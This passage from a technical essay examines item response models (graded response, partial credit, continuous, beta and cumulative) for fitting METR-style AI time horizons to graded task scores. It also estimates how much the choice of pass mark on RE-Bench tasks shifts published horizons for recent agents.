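Samejima tried the model on 883 junior high school pupils near Tokyo. In one puzzle, where letters stood for digits in a calculation, 202 pupils found the full solution, 187 worked out only the first two letters, and 494 didn't get that far. She estimated the difficulty of reaching the middle level at 0.21 standard deviations above average ability and the difficulty of a full solution at 1.02. These difficulties play the same role as level horizons, since a pupil with ability 0.21 has an even chance of getting at least the first two letters.

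To check the fit, she grouped pupils by their total score on 12 other questions and compared each group's predicted and observed results. The model fit this puzzle and one about classifying figures fairly well, but it fit another letter puzzle poorly. She suggested that the reasoning in that puzzle was more varied. A common slope is plausible when a question requires the same kind of thinking from start to finish. If it requires a chain of different skills, each part may separate strong from weak pupils to a different degree.

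### Merging levels, and a test of the common slope

With only two levels, full credit and no credit, the model has no free offset, and the chance of full credit follows METR's curve. The likelihood is then the one METR maximizes, except for the weights.

Merging levels doesn't change the parameters. Counting half credit as a failure leaves only the curve $60/(60+t)$ for the invented agent, with the same $h$ and $\beta$ as before. Counting it as a success leaves the curve $240/(240+t)$, whose slope is still 1 and whose horizon is the level horizon for half credit. An analyst therefore estimates the same quantities from graded data as from passes and failures, but graded data provides more information about them.

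This property makes the model easy to test. If the model is right, separate fits at several pass marks should give the same slope, apart from sampling error. Mertens and colleagues' curves for text-based work have nearly the same slope at ratings of 7 and 8, but the slope at 9 is about a fifth lower.

METR's bootstrap can test whether the slope is the same at both marks. For each random resample, the analyst fits the curve at both marks and records the difference between the slopes. If zero lies well outside the range of these differences, the assumption of a common slope is wrong. This test is better than comparing the slopes' confidence intervals, because the same runs enter every fit and their errors are correlated.

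Curves with different slopes cross somewhere, and on one side of the crossing their predictions are impossible. In the earlier example where half credit was much easier to get on some tasks than on others, the curve at the half mark had a slope of only about 0.64. If that curve is treated as logistic, it crosses the full-credit curve at about five minutes, and on shorter tasks the two fits make full credit more likely than half credit or better. For the ratings of 7, 8 and 9, the curves cross at extremely long human times, so the only harm is a slightly wrong shape.

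The slopes can also differ because of the suite's mix of tasks, as they did when only the two longest of four tasks gave partial credit. A graded response model avoids this distortion. With two levels for the short tasks and three for the long ones, it recovers the 60-minute horizon, the slope of 1 and the offset of $\ln 4$ exactly. This works only if a pass on a right-or-wrong task means the same as full credit on a graded one.

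### The partial credit model

Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, proposed an alternative that compares each level only with the one below it. Its slope is the same for every question. Muraki, in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model*, gave each question a slope of its own. For a horizon, the general form can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{level} = k)}{P(\text{level} = k-1)} = \left(\frac{h}{s_k}\right)^{\beta}.$$

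The step difficulty $s_k$ is measured in human time. At a slope of 1, it is the length of the right-or-wrong task that the agent would pass with the same odds as the step. On the 240-minute task, the invented agent's odds of half credit against none are $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. With $h = 60$ and $\beta = 1$, the step from none to half has a difficulty of $60/0.6 = 100$ minutes. The odds of full credit against half are $0.2/0.3 = 2/3$, so the step from half to full has a difficulty of $60/(2/3) = 90$ minutes.

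Finishing the task thus appears easier than getting halfway. This cannot happen under the graded response model, because a run with full credit has also reached half credit. Muraki explains that a step difficulty is the ability at which two neighbouring levels are equally likely, and that these points need not be in order. When they are reversed, the middle level is never the most likely result. Here, half credit is likelier than no credit only at horizons above 100 minutes, and likelier than full credit only at horizons below 90 minutes. At 95 minutes, where the chance of half credit peaks, the chances are about 34% for no credit, 32% for half and 34% for full.

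Real exams contain such items. Muraki fitted the model to 3,679 American eighth-graders' answers to 16 mathematics questions, four of which had more than two levels. On one question, 64% of pupils scored at the lowest level, 35% at the highest and 1% in between.

Reversed steps do carry information about how an agent earns its credit. Suppose a task consists of two independent checkpoints, each as hard as a 60-minute task. The agent with a 60-minute horizon passes each half the time, so it earns no credit in 25% of runs, half in 50% and full in 25%. The step difficulties come out at 30 and 120 minutes, although the checkpoints are equally hard. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, use an inequality of Newton's which implies that, for two independent checkpoints,

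$$P(\text{level} = 1)^2 \ge 4\,P(\text{level} = 0)\,P(\text{level} = 2).$$

At a slope of 1, the upper step must then be at least four times as difficult as the lower one. The invented agent's record violates the inequality because $0.3^2 = 0.09$ is far below $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so if its task has two checkpoints, runs that pass one must tend to pass the other.

Merging levels breaks this model. If half credit counts as a failure on the 240-minute task, an agent with horizon $h$ has odds of passing of

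$$\frac{(h/100)(h/90)}{1 + h/100}.$$

These odds grow almost in proportion to $h^2$ for weak agents but only in proportion to $h$ for very strong ones, so no single slope describes them. At $h = 60$ the local slope is about 1.6, or 1.4 if half credit counts as a success. Passes therefore can't follow an exact logistic curve if the levels follow a partial credit model, though they can if the levels follow a graded response model.

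The two models can be very hard to tell apart all the same:

| Human time | None | Half | Full | Odds of at least half | Odds of half against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6% | 14% | 80% | 16 | 2.4 |
| 1 hour | 20% | 30% | 50% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 16 hours | 80% | 14% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The invented agent's results in the table follow the graded response model exactly. Each fourfold increase in human time divides the odds of at least half credit by four, while the odds of half credit against none fall slowly at first and then quickly. Under a generalized partial credit model, the odds of half credit against none would also fall by a constant factor. Even so, if its step difficulties are in fixed proportion to human time, that model's best fit is within two and a half percentage points of the table's probability for every level. It puts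 the level horizons at 65 and 222 minutes instead of 60 and 240. A suite with a few dozen graded tasks could hardly detect such a difference.

The fitted slope in that example is 0.67, compared with 1 for the agent's pass-or-fail results. A suite that mixes right-or-wrong tasks with graded ones would therefore need Muraki's generalized form, because Masters's common slope would suit only one kind of task. In the eighth-grade data, questions with several levels also tended to have lower slopes than right-or-wrong ones, and letting the slopes differ between questions improved the fit significantly.

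### Which model suits which task?

Masters motivated the partial credit model with the idea that a person works through a question in steps and earns a point for each one completed. Many agent tasks have this structure. For example, an agent may have to repair a data pipeline before it can analyze the output. Verhelst and Verstralen argue that the model doesn't describe such tasks.

Their example is a calculation that starts with an addition and a division. The third step is a square root in one version and an integral that almost no 15-year-old can do in the other. Among pupils of a given ability, 10% score 0 in both versions, 45% score 1 and 45% score at least 2. With the square root, 30% finish and 15% stop at 2, so the odds of scoring 2 rather than 1 are one third. With the integral, nearly all of the 45% stop at 2, so the odds are close to one. The division is the same in both versions,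 but the partial credit model gives it a different step difficulty because the next step is different. An agent benchmark would have the same problem whenever its designers added a harder final stage.

A sequential model avoids the problem by estimating the chance that a run completes the next step after completing all the earlier ones. On the 240-minute task, the invented agent reaches half credit in 50% of its runs and finishes the task in 40% of those. The odds of completing the two steps are therefore 1 and two thirds, which correspond to step difficulties of 60 and 90 minutes at a slope of 1. Adding a new stage at the end of the task would not change either difficulty.

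The partial credit model is better suited to checklists. Verhelst and Verstralen prove that the number of yes-or-no items a person gets right within a group follows this model, even when success on one item makes success on another more likely. The model's step parameters absorb this dependence, so it doesn't have to be modeled separately. The theorem would suit a computer task with checkpoints that an agent can pass in any order. It requires every checkpoint to count equally, which rules out scores like those of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, where subtasks have different weights. It also requires scores on different tasks to be independent once ability is known.

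The graded response model is the natural choice when the levels are cuts on a single scale of quality, as with runtimes, counts of solved problems and the maintainers' ratings from "fundamental rework" to "could be merged as it is". It is also the only one of these models that is consistent with METR's curve at every pass mark, so an analyst can add levels on some tasks without changing what the horizon means.

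### Thin levels and shared offsets

Levels at which few runs end cause problems in all of these models. If no run ends at half credit, fitting the graded response model gives half credit an offset of zero, so the two curves coincide. In the partial credit model, the estimated step difficulties diverge to infinity. Muraki had a six-level question on which no pupil scored at the fifth level, and he treated it as having five levels. Merging a rarely used level into its neighbour is harmless in the graded response model, but it changes the remaining steps in the partial credit model.

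A harder decision is whether tasks should share their offsets. Muraki's *Fitting a Polytomous Item Response Model to Likert-Type Data* simplifies the graded response model in this way for questionnaires that use one response scale throughout. Each question has its own location, but all questions share the same distances between levels. In a horizon model, the location is log human time and the distances are the $d_k$.

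Questionnaires offer the same answers for each question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but designers of agent tasks award half credit for very different achievements. Offsets shared across tasks would therefore be wrong, and the error spreads to other parameters. Muraki simulated 30 questions with different steps, and a model with shared steps fitted them much worse than one with separate steps. When he also let the slopes vary, the slope estimates absorbed part of the misfit. In a horizon model, such errors in the slope distort the 80% horizon.

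Free offsets need more data. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR said that its suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, but it was discussing a more flexible curve for each agent. A joint fit to all agents has more data for each task, because 26 agents with six runs each give 156 runs. Many of those runs will still give little information about the offset, since weak agents score zero and strong ones get full marks. A compromise is to treat the offsets as draws from a common distribution, so that a task's offset stays near the average unless the task has many informative runs that support a different value.

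Agents can also share offsets, and this choice determines which differences between agents the model can detect. In the earlier example, a steady agent always earns half credit, and an erratic one earns full credit half the time and otherwise nothing. If both attempt a 240-minute task and each has its own offset, the steady agent's horizon is above 240 minutes at half credit and below it at full credit, while the erratic agent's two horizons are equal. If both must have the offset $\ln 4$ and a slope of 1, this task gives them the same estimates, 120 minutes for full credit and 480 for half, and the difference between the agents shows up only as a poor fit.

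Shared offsets help estimate horizons for weak agents. A pass-or-fail fit puts no lower limit on the horizon of an agent that never earns full credit. In a graded fit with shared offsets, the agent's half-credit runs determine its position on the scale, and other agents' runs determine how far full credit lies above half. The resulting full-credit horizon is finite, but it depends on the assumption that the step from half to full credit is as hard for the weak agent as for the others.

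### Tasks that are harder than their human time

All the formulas so far treat two tasks with the same human time as equally difficult. The best base for relaxing that assumption is the statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to 26 AI models' pass-or-fail results on METR's 228 tasks. It is an explanatory item response model, which means that known features of a task help to explain its difficulty. AI model $j$ succeeds at task $i$ with probability

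$$\tilde p_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha_j - \beta\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is ability and $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty. The curve $f$ is smooth and never falls as human time grows. The shift $\xi_{F(i)}$ is common to all tasks in the same family, and the residual $\varepsilon_i$ is how much harder or easier a task is than expected from its human time and family. Both $\xi_{F(i)}$ and $\varepsilon_i$ follow bell curves with a mean of zero, and their spread may vary with human time. The slope is the same for all AI models.

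Repeated runs of one task agree more often than even this model predicts, because an AI model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian therefore use a beta distribution to let the success probability for each pair of AI model and task vary around $\tilde p_{ij}$. One parameter, the correlation $\rho$ between runs, sets how much it varies.

For a new task of human time $t$ from a new family, the residuals spread difficulty around $f(\log_2 t)$. The 50% horizon is the $t$ at which the success rate, averaged over this spread, is one half. Because the spread is symmetric, this is the $t$ where $\alpha_j = \beta f(\log_2 t)$. An 80% horizon also depends on the width of the spread, because very hard tasks lower the average by more than very easy ones raise it.

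Nguyen and Fithian tested the model on task families they had left out of the fit. On average, it predicted the results better than a shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where $f$ is almost flat. For the strongest AI models, the curves nearly coincide.

To include graded scores, one would give each level an offset on the difficulty scale:

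$$P(\text{level} \ge k \mid \theta_i) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j - \beta(\theta_i - \delta_{ik})\big), \qquad \delta_{iK} = 0.$$

With only two levels, this model is the same as Nguyen and Fithian's. More levels require a Dirichlet distribution in place of the beta distribution, which it generalizes to several categories whose probabilities sum to 1. Merging categories of a Dirichlet distribution gives another Dirichlet distribution with the same correlation between runs, so merging levels in the extended model still leaves the parameters unchanged.

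A curved $f$ does change the link between level horizons. If every task has the same offset $\delta_k$, the horizon $t_k$ at level $k$ satisfies

$$f(\log_2 t_k) = f(\log_2 h) + \delta_k,$$

where $h$ is the full-credit horizon. The ratio $t_k/h$ is then no longer constant. Suppose, as an invented case, that difficulty rises by one unit for each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1. An offset of 0.39 stretches a full-credit horizon of 2 minutes to a half-credit horizon of 30 minutes, a factor of 15. The same offset stretches a horizon of 60 minutes to only about 79.

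If $f$ has a flat stretch, separate logistic fits at two pass marks could show different slopes even when the graded response model is right, because the flat stretch affects the two fits differently. A common-slope test on METR's data should therefore use the same flexible $f$ at both marks. The problem is smaller for tasks of several hours, where partial credit is most common, because $f$ is nearly straight there.

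Samejima noted that the ability scale has no natural unit, so nobody can tell whether two equal gaps in ability mean the same thing. She suggested easing this problem by linking the scale to an important external variable, perhaps choosing a scale on which the link is a straight line. METR later assumed such a line by using log human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimated abilities $\alpha_j$ to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities agreed almost perfectly with METR's horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than their own horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's numbers may measure a general ability on these tasks better than they measure time.

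### Graded fits in AI evaluation

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a graded response model to the ratings that seven AI models gave as judges of other systems' output, which included summaries, conversations, answers to questions and images. The rated text or image takes the place of the examinee, its quality is the ability, and the judge's prompt takes the place of the exam question. Each judge used the original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. In the model, every version had its own slope and its own thresholds between ratings, while the quality of each text or image stayed the same across versions.

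Choi and colleagues asked how stable the measurements were across the four versions and how much of the variation in estimated quality was real. No judge met the study's thresholds for both on every criterion. On three criteria for conversations, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised the share of real variation to at least 90% for all seven judges. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

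Choi and colleagues rejected the partial credit model because its slope is the same for all prompts, an objection that applies to Masters's version but not to Muraki's. They also had to deal with unused levels. A judge that gives only 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale has two estimable thresholds, while one that uses the whole scale has four. Comparing the judges' thresholds would therefore mislead, so they compared the estimated quality of the rated items instead.

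The same approach could help where people or AI judges score an agent's work. For code changes, the model would fit separate thresholds for each reviewer, which would distinguish harsh reviewing from poor patches. An agent's level horizons would then reflect a typical reviewer's standards instead of depending on who reviewed its patches.

Choi and colleagues' data don't include how long tasks take humans, so they can't be used to estimate horizons. Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues, and Kwa and colleagues all relate success to human time, but none of them fitted a graded response or partial credit model to agents' task scores.

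## How can scores without natural levels be modelled?

RE-Bench scores have no steps such as "half credit". They are runtimes, prediction errors, shares of problems solved and, in one task, a win rate. In that task, the agent trains GPT-2, a small, older language model, to be a chatbot. A larger language model compares the chatbot's answers with those of two other versions of GPT-2, and the score is the average share of comparisons the chatbot wins. An analyst can't tell from a win rate of 60% whether the work is half done or finished, and could just as well write the same result as odds or a logarithm.

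An analyst could cut such scores into bands and fit a graded response model. By the formula given earlier, ten bands with equal numbers of scores would keep 99% of the information, but every task would need nine thresholds. Many agents can also score exactly 0, when nothing they tried worked, or exactly 1.

Models for raw scores replace the list of levels with a curve. Let $\theta_j$ be the ability of agent $j$, and let $B_i(s)$ be the difficulty of reaching a score of at least $s$ on task $i$, measured on the same scale. Then

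$$P(S \ge s) = F\big(\theta_j - B_i(s)\big),$$

where $F$ rises from 0 to 1 and $F(0) = 1/2$. The agent reaches $s$ in half of its runs when its ability equals $B_i(s)$. Samejima's continuous model assumes a shape for $B_i$, and cumulative models estimate the shape from the data. Beta models describe the distribution of scores directly.

### Samejima's continuous response model

In 1973 Samejima extended her graded response model by letting the number of levels grow without limit, as Li and Shin (2025) explain in *An Extended Two-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses*. Her continuous model converts a score between 0 and 1 into log-odds, $z_s = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and assumes that an agent's log-odds follow a bell curve. The chance of reaching $s$ is

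$$P(S \ge s) = \Phi\left(a_i\left(\theta_j - b_i - \frac{z_s}{\alpha_i}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the median score is one half, $\alpha_i$ sets how fast the log-odds rise with ability, and a larger $a_i$ means less luck. Three numbers therefore describe a task, however many different scores occur.

In the simplest version for a horizon, $b_i$ is log human time and all tasks share the same $\alpha$. An agent whose median score is one half on tasks of length $h$ then reaches a score of $s$ in half of its runs at a human time of

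$$t_s = h\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $h = 120$ minutes and $\alpha = 1$, the level horizon is 120 minutes at a pass mark of 0.5, 30 minutes at 0.8 and about 13 minutes at 0.9. The analyst fits the model once and can then put any pass mark into the formula.

The model can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. Analysts usually move such scores slightly inward, and the size of the move affects the estimates. Suppose two of an agent's eight runs score 0 and the other six have log-odds that average zero. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 lowers the average log-odds by 1.15, which divides the implied horizon by 3.2 if $\alpha = 1$. Replacing them with 0.0001 divides the horizon by 10. *Zero and One Inflated Item Response Theory Models for Bounded Continuous Data* (Molenaar et al.) finds, in real and simulated data, that such adjustments can greatly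 change the estimates even when only 5% of scores lie at one end.

One alternative is a truncated bell curve, which Müller proposed and Chou, Sung and Yang (2025) implement in *Continuous Rating Scale Analytics (CoRSA)*. This model accepts scores of exactly 0 and 1 without adjustment, but it treats 0 as one point on a continuous scale, so it can't reproduce a large number of identical zeros.

Chou and colleagues also note that, in Samejima's model, a response gives equally precise information at every level of ability. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a score that reveals the quality of a run exactly. The property can't hold for an agent that scores 0 every time.

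*Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) adapts continuous item models to compare algorithms across many datasets. It swaps the usual roles of respondents and items, which gives each algorithm a measure of consistency and a "difficulty limit" for the problems it can handle. The difficulty limit resembles a horizon, but its scale comes from how well the algorithms did on each dataset, so it isn't measured in hours of human time.

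### Beta models

A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and can be bell-shaped, flat or concentrated near both ends. Noel and Dauvier used it for an item model in 2007. Written for a horizon with a slope of 1, their model is

$$S \sim \text{Beta}\left(\sqrt{h/t},\ \sqrt{t/h}\right), \qquad E[S] = \frac{h}{h+t}.$$

The expected score follows METR's formula, so $h$ is the mean-score horizon that a fractional fit estimates. The beta distribution also gives the probability of reaching any particular mark. At $t = h$ both parameters are 1 and every score is equally likely, so the agent reaches 0.8 in 20% of its runs. With $h = 120$ minutes, solving numerically shows that the agent reaches 0.8 half the time on tasks of about 45 minutes. Samejima's model gave the same 120 minutes for a mark of 0.5, but 30 minutes for 0.8. The horizon at a strict mark therefore depends on the distribution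 that the analyst assumes.

Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, pointed out that Noel and Dauvier's model gives every item the same slope. In their own version, ability $\theta$ and difficulty $\delta$ both lie between 0 and 1, and the odds of the expected score are

$$\frac{E[S]}{1-E[S]} = \left(\frac{\theta/(1-\theta)}{\delta/(1-\delta)}\right)^{a}.$$

If the odds of $\theta$ are proportional to $h$ and those of $\delta$ to $t$, this is $(h/t)^a$, which is METR's formula again. Chen and colleagues tested their model on students' answers from 33 online courses. On every course it predicted held-out answers better than Noel and Dauvier's model with a slope added. They attributed this to their model's more flexible curves, but the two models can produce exactly the same expected scores once ability is converted to log-odds. The difference in accuracy is probably due to the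 starting values and the fitting procedure.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble determining the sign of the slope. A high score can mean that ability exceeds difficulty on an item with a positive slope, or that ability is below difficulty on an item with a negative slope. Setting each task's difficulty from the time humans take would remove this ambiguity, because the analyst would know in advance which tasks should be harder.

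Li and Shin designed their model for exams that mix multiple-choice questions with coding tasks marked by percentage, a mixture much like METR's suite. They keep the standard logistic curve for the expected score and add a precision parameter $\varphi$. With $p$ from METR's formula, the model can be written as

$$S \sim \text{Beta}\big(\varphi p,\ \varphi(1-p)\big), \qquad \text{Var}(S) = \frac{p(1-p)}{1+\varphi}.$$

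A large $\varphi$ means that an agent scores about the same every time. As $\varphi$ approaches zero, nearly all scores move to 0 or 1 and the model becomes the usual pass/fail model. Giving each agent its own $\varphi$ makes it possible to tell steady agents from erratic ones, which a fractional fit cannot do.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which presents a method for ranking language models with few test questions, also uses the logistic curve for the mean score but adds bell-curve noise. It rejects the beta distribution because that would lose the connection to right-or-wrong item models and complicate the Fisher information. The first objection doesn't apply to Li and Shin's model, which keeps the same curve for the mean. A drawback of bell-curve noise is that it allows impossible scores. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 31% of predicted scores would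 exceed 1.

Beta models share Samejima's problem with exact zeros and ones, and *Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) deals with it by mixing a beta distribution with a separate probability at one end. *Bayesian structured additive quantile regression for inflated bounded data* (2026) gives the general form, with probability $p_0$ at zero and $p_1$ at one. The chance of reaching a mark $c$ above zero is then

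$$P(S \ge c) = p_1 + (1 - p_0 - p_1)\,P(X \ge c),$$

where $X$ follows the beta distribution. Suppose that on four-hour tasks an agent scores 0 in 30% of runs and 1 in 10%, and that the rest of its scores are spread evenly. It reaches 0.5 in 40% of runs and 0.8 in 22%, so both level horizons are shorter than four hours. Finding them requires separate curves for how $p_0$, $p_1$ and the beta distribution change with human time, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen graded tasks. Li and Shin add that a beta distribution can itself put many scores close to 0 and 1, so it is hard to tell whether the extra probabilities are needed.

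### Cumulative models

A cumulative model drops the assumption about scale and uses only the order of the scores. On each task, $B_i$ can be any curve that never falls as the score rises:

$$P(S \ge s) = \sigma\big(\theta_j - B_i(s)\big).$$

*Asymptotic Properties for Cumulative Probability Models for Continuous Outcomes* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2022) explains how to fit such a curve. The likelihood is highest when $B_i$ rises only at scores that occur in the data, so the fit is the same as that of an ordered-level model in which every distinct score is a level. Ordinary software for ordered outcomes can therefore fit it.

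Converting seconds to log seconds doesn't change the order of the runs, so it doesn't change the abilities or the chances of reaching any given runtime. The choice of reference solution also no longer matters, and the model still works if an agent beats it. Zeros form the lowest level. Medical measurements have the same problem when an instrument can't register values below some limit, and *Penalized Cumulative Probability Model for a Continuous Outcome Subject to Detection Limits* applies a cumulative model to them.

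This flexibility requires more parameters. *Doubly Robust Estimators of Quantile Treatment Effects With Semiparametric Cumulative Probability Models* (2026) raises the concern that their number grows with the data. If 26 agents each make six runs at a task and no two scores are equal, the task needs 155 thresholds.

Li, Tian and colleagues simulated datasets with 100 to 5,000 observations and found that the estimated curve was accurate in the middle but biased at extreme values. The regression coefficients, which correspond to agents' abilities here, were hardly affected. Even when the researchers lumped the outer 71% of outcomes into two end groups, the standard deviation of one coefficient in samples of 100 rose only from 0.228 to 0.260. An analyst can therefore trust the comparison between agents more than the difficulty of a score that only two or three runs have reached. If the pass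 mark is such a score, the error carries over to the horizon.

### Where the pass mark comes back

An analyst can fit a cumulative model, or a Samejima model with a free difficulty for each task, to many agents' scores without using human times. Adding log human time to $B_i(s)$ would not change the fit, because the curve for each task can already move up or down freely. The fit ranks the agents and shows how far apart they are, in log-odds instead of minutes.

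To get a horizon, someone has to say which score counts as done and how long people take to reach it. Call the score $m_i$ and the time $t_i$. The analyst plots the difficulties $B_i(m_i)$ against log human time and draws a line, $B = \beta \ln t + k$. Agent $j$'s horizon is the time at which the line reaches its ability:

$$\ln h_j = \frac{\theta_j - k}{\beta}.$$

Suppose a suite has two tasks. The score that people reach in one hour on the first task has a difficulty of 0, and the score they reach in eight hours on the second has a difficulty of 1.66. The line through these points has a slope of 0.8, and an agent with an ability of 1 has a horizon of 3.5 hours. If better testers raise the eight-hour score and its difficulty rises to 2.5, the slope becomes 1.2 and the horizon drops to 2.3 hours. Only the line has to be redrawn, because the agent's ability and the two task curves stay the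 same.

Unlike binarizing, this approach lets anyone change the pass mark later. If a laboratory published the abilities and task curves, a reader who thought the testers' mean was too lenient could find the horizon for a stricter score, provided they knew how long people need to reach it.

### Several marks from one task

RE-Bench alone isn't enough to estimate the slope of that line, because METR gives each task only one mark and sets the human time at eight hours for all of them. Those marks are based on human attempts from Wijk and colleagues, who built RE-Bench in 2024.

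A record of how people's scores rise during their attempts would show how long they take to reach each of several marks. On a graded task, a single eight-hour attempt can yield a score for every hour if the scoring script runs on saved copies of the work. A right-or-wrong task would need an impractical number of attempts to produce such a record.

This example uses invented results for Optimize LLM Foundry, the task of speeding up a training script. As before, scores run from 0 at 400 seconds to 1 at 100 seconds. An agent makes eight runs, and the resulting scripts take 390, 300, 270, 250, 240, 220, 190 and 160 seconds.

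| Human time | Testers' mean score | Equivalent runtime | Agent runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.25 | 283 seconds | 6 of 8 |
| 4 hours | 0.40 | 230 seconds | 3 of 8 |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | 200 seconds | 2 of 8 |

METR's current rule uses only the last row. A pass rate of 25% at eight hours implies a horizon of two hours if the slope is 0.8, but that row alone can't confirm the slope. With all three rows, the horizon implied by this task is between two and four hours, because the agent passes more than half its runs at the two-hour mark and fewer than half at the four-hour mark.

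Fitting METR's formula to the three pass rates as if they came from separate tasks would count every run three times. The 160-second run passes all three marks, and the 390-second run fails all three. A better fit assigns each run to one band. Two runs fall below the two-hour mark, three between the two-hour and four-hour marks, one between the four-hour and eight-hour marks, and two above. With $p_t$ for the chance of reaching the mark that people reach in $t$ hours, the log-likelihood is

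$$2\ln(1-p_2) + 3\ln(p_2-p_4) + \ln(p_4-p_8) + 2\ln p_8.$$

This is a graded response model in which people's times, not the agents' runs, set the distances between levels. It gives a horizon of about 3.5 hours and a slope of about 1.6. The slope for one task will often be steeper than the slope for a whole suite, because the suite's curve also averages over tasks that AI models are relatively good or bad at. Mixing within-task pairs into the suite without correcting for this difference could artificially lengthen 80% horizons.

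The human data in the table has weaknesses too. Testers who know they have eight hours may spend the first two reading code and planning, so their two-hour scores would understate what people could do with a two-hour deadline. If most of them hadn't yet changed the script, the two-hour mark would be close to 0 and almost any run would pass it. Scores may also level off later. If the mean rises only from 0.48 to 0.50 between the sixth and eighth hours, an error of 0.02 in the testers' mean could change the matching human time from six hours to eight. Asking separate groups to work for two, four and eight hours would avoid the planning problem, but it would cost far more than saving copies of one group's work.

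Counting each run once also doesn't make the marks independent. If speeding up training scripts suits AI models, the agent will do well at all three marks. In the extreme case where this advantage is identical at every mark and accounts for all the uncertainty, treating the three pairs as three tasks would understate the standard error by 42%.

METR's family weights would only partly correct for this. If three marks are treated as a family of three tasks, each gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the environment's total weight rises from 1 to 1.73. Dividing by the family's size instead of its square root would keep the total at 1, and Kwa and colleagues tried that weighting as a robustness check. For the confidence interval, METR's bootstrap would have to draw or omit all the marks from one environment together, along with the runs they come from.

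## How much do published horizons depend on the choice?

A different pass mark could change a recent agent's horizon by tens of percent, and perhaps by a factor of two, which is about as much as most of the other choices METR has tested. The effect has to be estimated from indirect evidence because the robustness checks that Kwa and colleagues list include a fit to raw scores but no second pass mark.

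### Which tasks a new mark could affect

A pass mark matters only on graded tasks. In METR's January 2026 suite, all five RE-Bench tasks are graded and none of the SWAA tasks are. Kwa and colleagues don't say how many of the 157 HCAST tasks are graded, so the suite could contain anywhere from a handful of graded tasks to several dozen or more. They also don't break down the graded HCAST tasks by human time.

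Five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more come from RE-Bench. METR doesn't name the five long tasks whose human times it measured, but they are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the older suite had six such tasks and the 2025 paper's appendix refers to six RE-Bench tasks. If so, the human time for every HCAST task of that length is estimated rather than measured.

METR's public repository, eval-analysis-public, holds data for both versions of the suite. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of these files, counted 41,629 runs on the older version's 170 tasks and 24,008 on the newer version's 228. The two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they aren't independent tests of any result. METR didn't specify in its announcement whether the files include graded scores as well as passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian used passes and failures, as did *METR's data can't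 distinguish between trajectories*, an online post that fits an item response model to the newer data.

An outsider with the graded scores could raise and lower the RE-Bench pass marks in small steps, refit every agent at each step and plot the horizons against the mark. Someone who has only passes and failures could still find rough limits by counting every RE-Bench run first as a failure and then as a pass. For an agent with a horizon near eight hours, no pass mark on those five tasks could move the estimate much beyond those limits. A statistician who works with METR noted in the comments on the post that the files also label each human time as measured or estimated, so an analyst could check whether the result depends on the estimated times.

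### Five tasks and several hours

In the 2025 paper, only o4-mini (27%) and o3 (40%) passed more than a few of their RE-Bench runs. Each agent had 56 runs, eight at each of seven tasks, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4% success rate corresponds to about two passes. An older agent, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 11%, or about six. Raising the pass marks could hardly have lowered the success rates of agents that were already failing nearly every run, though lowering the marks could have raised them. Kwa and colleagues also refitted the data without RE-Bench, and they describe their results as largely robust to this and their other checks.

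By early 2026 the situation had changed. METR lists the public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 had passed fewer than all its runs, and four of them come from RE-Bench:

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2 as a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve Rust problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
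| Repair a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |

The list leaves out the fifth task, so Opus 4.5 must have passed every run of it, which makes its average over the five tasks 40%. Opus 4.6 averaged between 77%, if it failed every run of the fifth task, and 97%, if it passed them all.

According to METR, these results account for almost all of the drop in Opus 4.6's 50% horizon when the public tasks are left out, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other agents, leaving out those tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

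Five of the 228 tasks can shift the horizon partly because of how METR weights them. Each RE-Bench task appears to be its own family and so gets the full weight of 1. With about 80 families in the suite, the five tasks carry roughly 4–5% of the total weight. They also lie near the agent's horizon, where a pass or failure gives the most information about where the curve crosses 50%.

The rest of the explanation is that the curve is shallow. By METR's figures, Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.6. The fitted curve predicts 56% success on eight-hour tasks. The curve fitted without the public tasks has an 80% horizon of about 51 minutes and a slope of 0.65, and it predicts 48%. This eight-point difference in predicted success corresponds to a difference of nearly five hours in the 50% horizon.

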